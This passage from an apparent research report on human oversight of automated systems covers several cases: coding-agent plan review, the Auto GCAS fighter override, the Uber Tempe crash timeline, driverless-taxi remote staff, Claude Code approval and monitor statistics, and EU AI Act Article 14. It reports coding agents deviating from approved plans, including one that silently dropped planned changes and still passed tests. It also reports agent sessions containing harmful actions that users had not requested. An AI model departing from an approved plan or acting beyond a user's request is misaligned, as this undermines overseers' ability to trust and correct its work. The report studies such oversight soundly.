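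| Average review and revision time | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Separate questions, requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the program should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

With the new tool, people raised more points about what the program should do and how to check it. The time includes the agent's revisions, but people asked for 21 rounds of revision with each tool, so extra rounds do not explain the difference in time. The approved plans included 111 of the 137 points and left out only two that called for a change, so the agents did nearly everything people asked, at least in the written plans. People raised no points in seven of the 32 sessions.

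People's sense of understanding improved more than their measured understanding. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 participants said the new tool gave them a better grasp of what the agent would do. They also trusted it more and were more willing to let the agent proceed. But neither their scores on a short quiz nor their ratings of whether they could explain the plan to a colleague differed significantly. Gajcin and Dusparic similarly found that explanations of crashes raised people's confidence without improving their judgement. Designers therefore cannot take greater confidence as proof of better understanding, although a quiz with only three questions and 16 participants could have missed a modest improvement.

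It is also unclear whether the additional review produced better programs. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 approved plans without further help, and every resulting program passed all the tests of the requested behaviour, as did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were too easy to reveal a benefit from planning or from reviewing the plan more carefully.

### Written plans and motor commands

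A written plan is easier for a person to inspect than a robot's action sequence. It uses ordinary words and often states a purpose that joint positions do not reveal. The agent can also wait ten minutes while a person looks up facts, asks questions and proposes a better plan. If a robot waits that long, it may fall over or a hand may move into its path. PHIL's operator, by contrast, has about a second to notice a bad movement and squeeze a trigger.

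The disadvantage of a plan written in words is that approving it does not determine what the agent will do. A robot that receives sixteen target positions will send them to its motors unless something intervenes, but a step such as "choose a suitable itinerary" leaves the choice open until the agent acts. In the trip task that He and colleagues set, the written plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. The person could not have seen this by reading the plan, and could correct it only when the assistant proposed the itinerary.

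Across the study, the assistant produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 tasks where it had a fully correct plan. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right actions but gave at least one of them a wrong detail, such as an amount or a date. In most of the others, it could not produce a valid action. Newer coding agents also depart from their plans. In the study by Felder and colleagues, one agent changed the underlying data system but left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions, and its program still passed the tests of requested behaviour. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by coding agents, which found that the agents often deviated from plans they were instructed to follow, and that a poor plan gave worse results than no plan.

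The agent can make mistakes when it turns a written step into commands, so a supervisor has to check the actions as well as the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of developers, describes joint planning as a way to agree on the goal and make later checks easier. Felder and colleagues note that some developers in earlier interviews instead treated the approved plan as a stand-in for the agent's work, and so reviewed the code less carefully.

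The way people decide when to check also suits software better than robots. In the preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people often decided whether to look further by seeing whether the result appeared to work, and said that failures brought their attention back. A programmer can usually wait for a failure before checking because the old version of the code still exists. For someone working beside a robot arm, that failure may be the collision that the preview was supposed to prevent.

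Where a large model instructs a smaller policy in words, as in Kim and colleagues' system, a robot could display the current instruction next to the predicted path. If "pick up the carrot" appeared beside a line leading to the pot, the operator could see that something was wrong without remembering the order of the steps. The displayed words would have to match the instruction the policy actually received, and the operator would still have only about a second to compare them with the path.

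## Records from deployed systems and accident investigations

Supervisors of machines in everyday use may go weeks without seeing a failure, whereas participants in an experiment expect something to happen soon. Records from everyday use can show whether supervisors still step in when needed.

Only some of these records concern learned policies. Software agents are the clearest case, because a large language model chooses their actions. Driverless taxis also use learned components, but in their accounts of their remote staff, the companies don't explain how much of the driving comes from a learned policy. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the parts that failed included rules its engineers had set, such as a delay before emergency braking. The US Air Force's system for pulling fighter jets out of dives uses a programmed manoeuvre. Those two cases are relevant only by analogy.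 None of the records describes a machine that commits to a list of motor commands the way Sequence Reinforcement Learning does.

Field records also lack a comparison group, because nobody can replay a dangerous moment on a real road with and without a preview. Investigators study crashes in detail, but there is usually no accident to investigate when someone stops a machine in time. A log may show the intervention but not what would have happened without it.

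### A system that overrides the pilot

US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people (Fabara, *Keeping the warfighter safe*, 2012). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent such crashes, which can happen when a pilot passes out, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target.

Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. To find the last safe moment to recover, the system must account for the recovery manoeuvre as well as the current dive. When the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can end the recovery at any time, and a disoriented pilot can start one manually without working out which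 way is up.

A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres of height during a 5-g pull-up, ignoring the time it needs to roll upright. If the system acted one second earlier, it would take control 125 metres higher. A pilot on a low-level flight or a strafing run may intend to fly through those 125 metres.

An unneeded recovery, which engineers call a nuisance activation, would spoil the pilot's manoeuvre, and a pilot who had experienced several might start to cancel recoveries that were needed. After tests in 2010 with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, the developers adjusted the predictions, the height margins and the recoveries themselves, partly to reduce nuisance activations. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives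 the same reason for late action in a successor system that also prevents mid-air collisions. Because that system waits until the last instant, pilots can still practise close-range combat.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the figures as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. It also describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled up harder.

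An unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have crashed without the override. Other saves may be less certain, since a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The total is at least plausible given the earlier crash rate. The 34 earlier crashes average about 2.6 a year, and the ten saves that the laboratory had confirmed by July 2020 average about 1.7 a year, although the number of aircraft and the hours they flew may have differed. The official count leaves out nuisance activations, so it can't be used to weigh the saves against unnecessary interventions.

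Here the machine overrides the person, the reverse of the original claim. The pilot has not committed to any sequence of actions, so the software has to predict the jet's path. It can do so because the ground does not move and the jet's momentum limits where it can go in the next few seconds. The software also has a tested recovery ready, much like the robot filter that always keeps a checked stopping motion available.

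### The Tempe crash in seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

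| Seconds before impact | What the software classified and predicted | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, with no predicted path | Car travelled at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | – |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | – |
| 3.9 | A vehicle, driving along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | – |
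| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | – |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, riding along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around it was no longer possible; braking delay began |
| About 1 | – | Operator looked up |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Delay ended; alarm sounded; car planned to slow gently |
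| 0.02 | – | Operator began to steer |
| 0 | – | Car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The predictions kept changing because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without that history, it could not detect that the woman was walking steadily across the road. It therefore either treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would move as vehicles and bicycles usually do in that lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

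Uber had deliberately delayed emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. When the software detected one, it held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

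The effect of the one-second delay can be estimated from the NTSB's figures. Local police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed about 21 metres to stop. If it had started braking fully then, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to act, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph. By the end of the delay, even instant full braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph. Both Uber and the developers of Auto GCAS delayed action to avoid false alarms, but Auto GCAS waits only as long as its recovery manoeuvre can still prevent a crash.

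The operator had a tablet that showed the route and the car's movement. If it had also shown the car's planned path, that path would have looked safe until it was too late to stop. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the plan was for the car to stay in its lane and slow for a right turn ahead. A driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would have had to notice the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop completely, and at that moment the software still predicted a stationary bicycle outside the car's path.

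A display of the software's changing classifications might have alerted the operator earlier, but only if she had been looking at it. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the console, and records show that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had an unobstructed view of the pedestrian from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from monitoring a reliable machine. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

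An independent automatic check looks more promising. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay, left the Volvo systems on and changed its software to retain an object's past positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

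### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people who can help from a distance. In early 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described this work in letters to US senator Edward Markey. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures for communication delays. These figures cover only the time a signal takes to travel one way, not the time a person takes to understand the scene.

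| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve driving choices the vehicle proposes, or suggest others | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's proposed plan, or suggest another path | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
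| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | At worst 333 ms |

Motional's procedure comes closest to inspecting a plan before it runs. When the vehicle encounters an ambiguous situation, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops safely and sends a remote worker a description and a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another. A stopped car can usually wait for an answer, so the main drawback of the review is delay. Zoox's staff can also see the vehicle's planned actions.

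Approval does not commit the vehicle to the plan. According to Motional's letter, the driving system checks its surroundings again when it carries out the manoeuvre, and will not proceed if, for example, something is in the way. The other companies also leave safety to the vehicle, except in the rare cases when Tesla's staff drive. A vehicle can therefore still react to a cyclist who appears after the approval, which avoids one danger of holding a sequence for review.

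Remote staff are not there to prevent an imminent collision. According to Waymo's letter, the average time between a vehicle's request and the reply is "a matter of seconds", and the vehicle usually resolves the question itself before anyone answers. Waymo's staff do not watch the vehicles continuously. Axios reports in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that about 70 of them are on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43. Staff have a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training.

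Even this limited human role can become a bottleneck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights in one day. The vehicles could treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests to a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the requests formed a backlog, and that delayed answers added to congestion in some cases. A fleet that waits for approval needs enough staff to respond when many vehicles have the same problem at once.

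A person's answer can also make matters worse. In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Nobody was hurt. The vehicle behaved correctly until it received the answer, and its own checks did not reject the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and it is unclear what the worker could see.

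In another case, a Waymo vehicle braked from 17 mph but still hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote worker called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the vehicle to the kerb.

None of the seven companies told the senator how often remote staff intervene. Without that number and a count of correct and mistaken answers, outsiders cannot calculate how much the staff improve safety. Motional says its remote assistance has never played a role in a crash or near miss, but does not say how many crashes its staff prevented.

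### How often people stop software agents

Coding agents generate much more data about human intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action, and users could also interrupt it while it worked.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

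Anthropic suggests that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that explanation, but they do not show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help. Most of these reasons concern getting the work done, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of how often people prevent harm. A language model sorted the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations.

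The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As with driverless taxis, much of the contact with people begins with a request from the machine. Such requests help only when the machine detects its own uncertainty, and the Tempe car never requested help while its classifications were changing.

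Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. This is some of the best field evidence that people engage more with a sequence than with its separate steps. But a user may reject a sound plan as a matter of taste, and in the controlled study of everyday tasks, people who changed plans were no better at recognising the flawed ones.

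Most of the single actions were probably safe, so their approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced the text of one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. A software classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length, but Anthropic does not report how many safe commands it would have blocked in that test. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects.

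Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that the classifier checked. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. In August 2026 the company made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A runtime monitor has thus largely replaced human review of routine actions, although Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

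### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

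The article sets no maximum reaction time and does not require a preview of future actions. A stop button may meet the requirement for a way to interrupt the system, but oversight would hardly be effective if the overseer could not press it in time.

These rules were due to apply in August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 postpone the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have their own safety laws. However, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act excludes military systems, and a coding agent does not normally count as high-risk.
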